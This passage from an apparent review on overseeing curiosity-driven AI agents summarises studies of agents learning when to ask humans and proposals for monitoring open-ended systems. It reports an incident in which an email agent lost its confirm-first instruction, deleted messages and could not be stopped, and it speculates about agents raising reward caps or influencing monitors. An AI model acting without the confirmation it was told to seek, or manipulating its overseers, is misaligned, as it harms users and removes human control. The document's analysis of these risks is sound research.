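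The second test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools such as email or a smart lock. Overman and Bayati trained on 114 of them and tested on the other 30. The agent learned to ask in 99.4 per cent of risky situations and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, averaged over ten runs. A second language model played the human and was trained at the same time on the same reward, so the test doesn't show how an agent would treat a person who gets bored or disagrees with it.

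Neither experiment included a curiosity reward. Overman and Bayati do prove a weaker result for players who each have a private reward of at most $\kappa$ per step on top of the shared one. A switch to acting alone that benefits the agent can then cost the human at most

$$\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma}.$$

The guarantee is fairly weak even when the bonus is small. With a novelty bonus of at most 0.01 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 4, which equals the total penalty for asking 40 questions in the gridworld.

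### Proposals for open-ended AI

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define open-ended AI as systems that keep producing things an observer finds new and can learn from. An autotelic agent with an endless supply of goals could fit this description. To oversee such systems, they suggest that people decide which results go on to the next round, that lightweight monitors screen everything and escalate doubtful cases, and that overseers keep learning along with the system. They also suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour known to be safe, limiting how much novelty or complexity each step may add, and repeating safety tests throughout the system's life.

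The limit on novelty is most relevant to vetoes. This reference adds a version in which the software caps the learning-progress reward at 0.20 per session. The kettle and the cups then earn the robot the same reward, so a veto on the kettle doesn't reduce its reward in that session. But the cap also removes the robot's reason to prefer the goal at which it would improve faster. A far-sighted robot would also get more reward if it could raise the cap.

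Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma: improving any two makes the third worse. They illustrate this but do not prove it, and the glued drawer is a small counterexample, since a well-chosen veto there speeds up learning. They describe their proposals as research directions, not complete solutions, and report no experiments. No one has yet tested how much each proposal would slow an agent's learning, or whether a novelty-seeking agent would learn to influence the people or monitors that filter its results.

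One incident they describe involved OpenClaw, a software agent working through a user's email. The user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. When the agent's memory filled up, the software that compressed the memory dropped this instruction. The agent began deleting messages, and the user could not stop it remotely. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent gained by losing the instruction. Like the indifferent robot with the unplugged tablet, it apparently had no reason to keep the approval process working.
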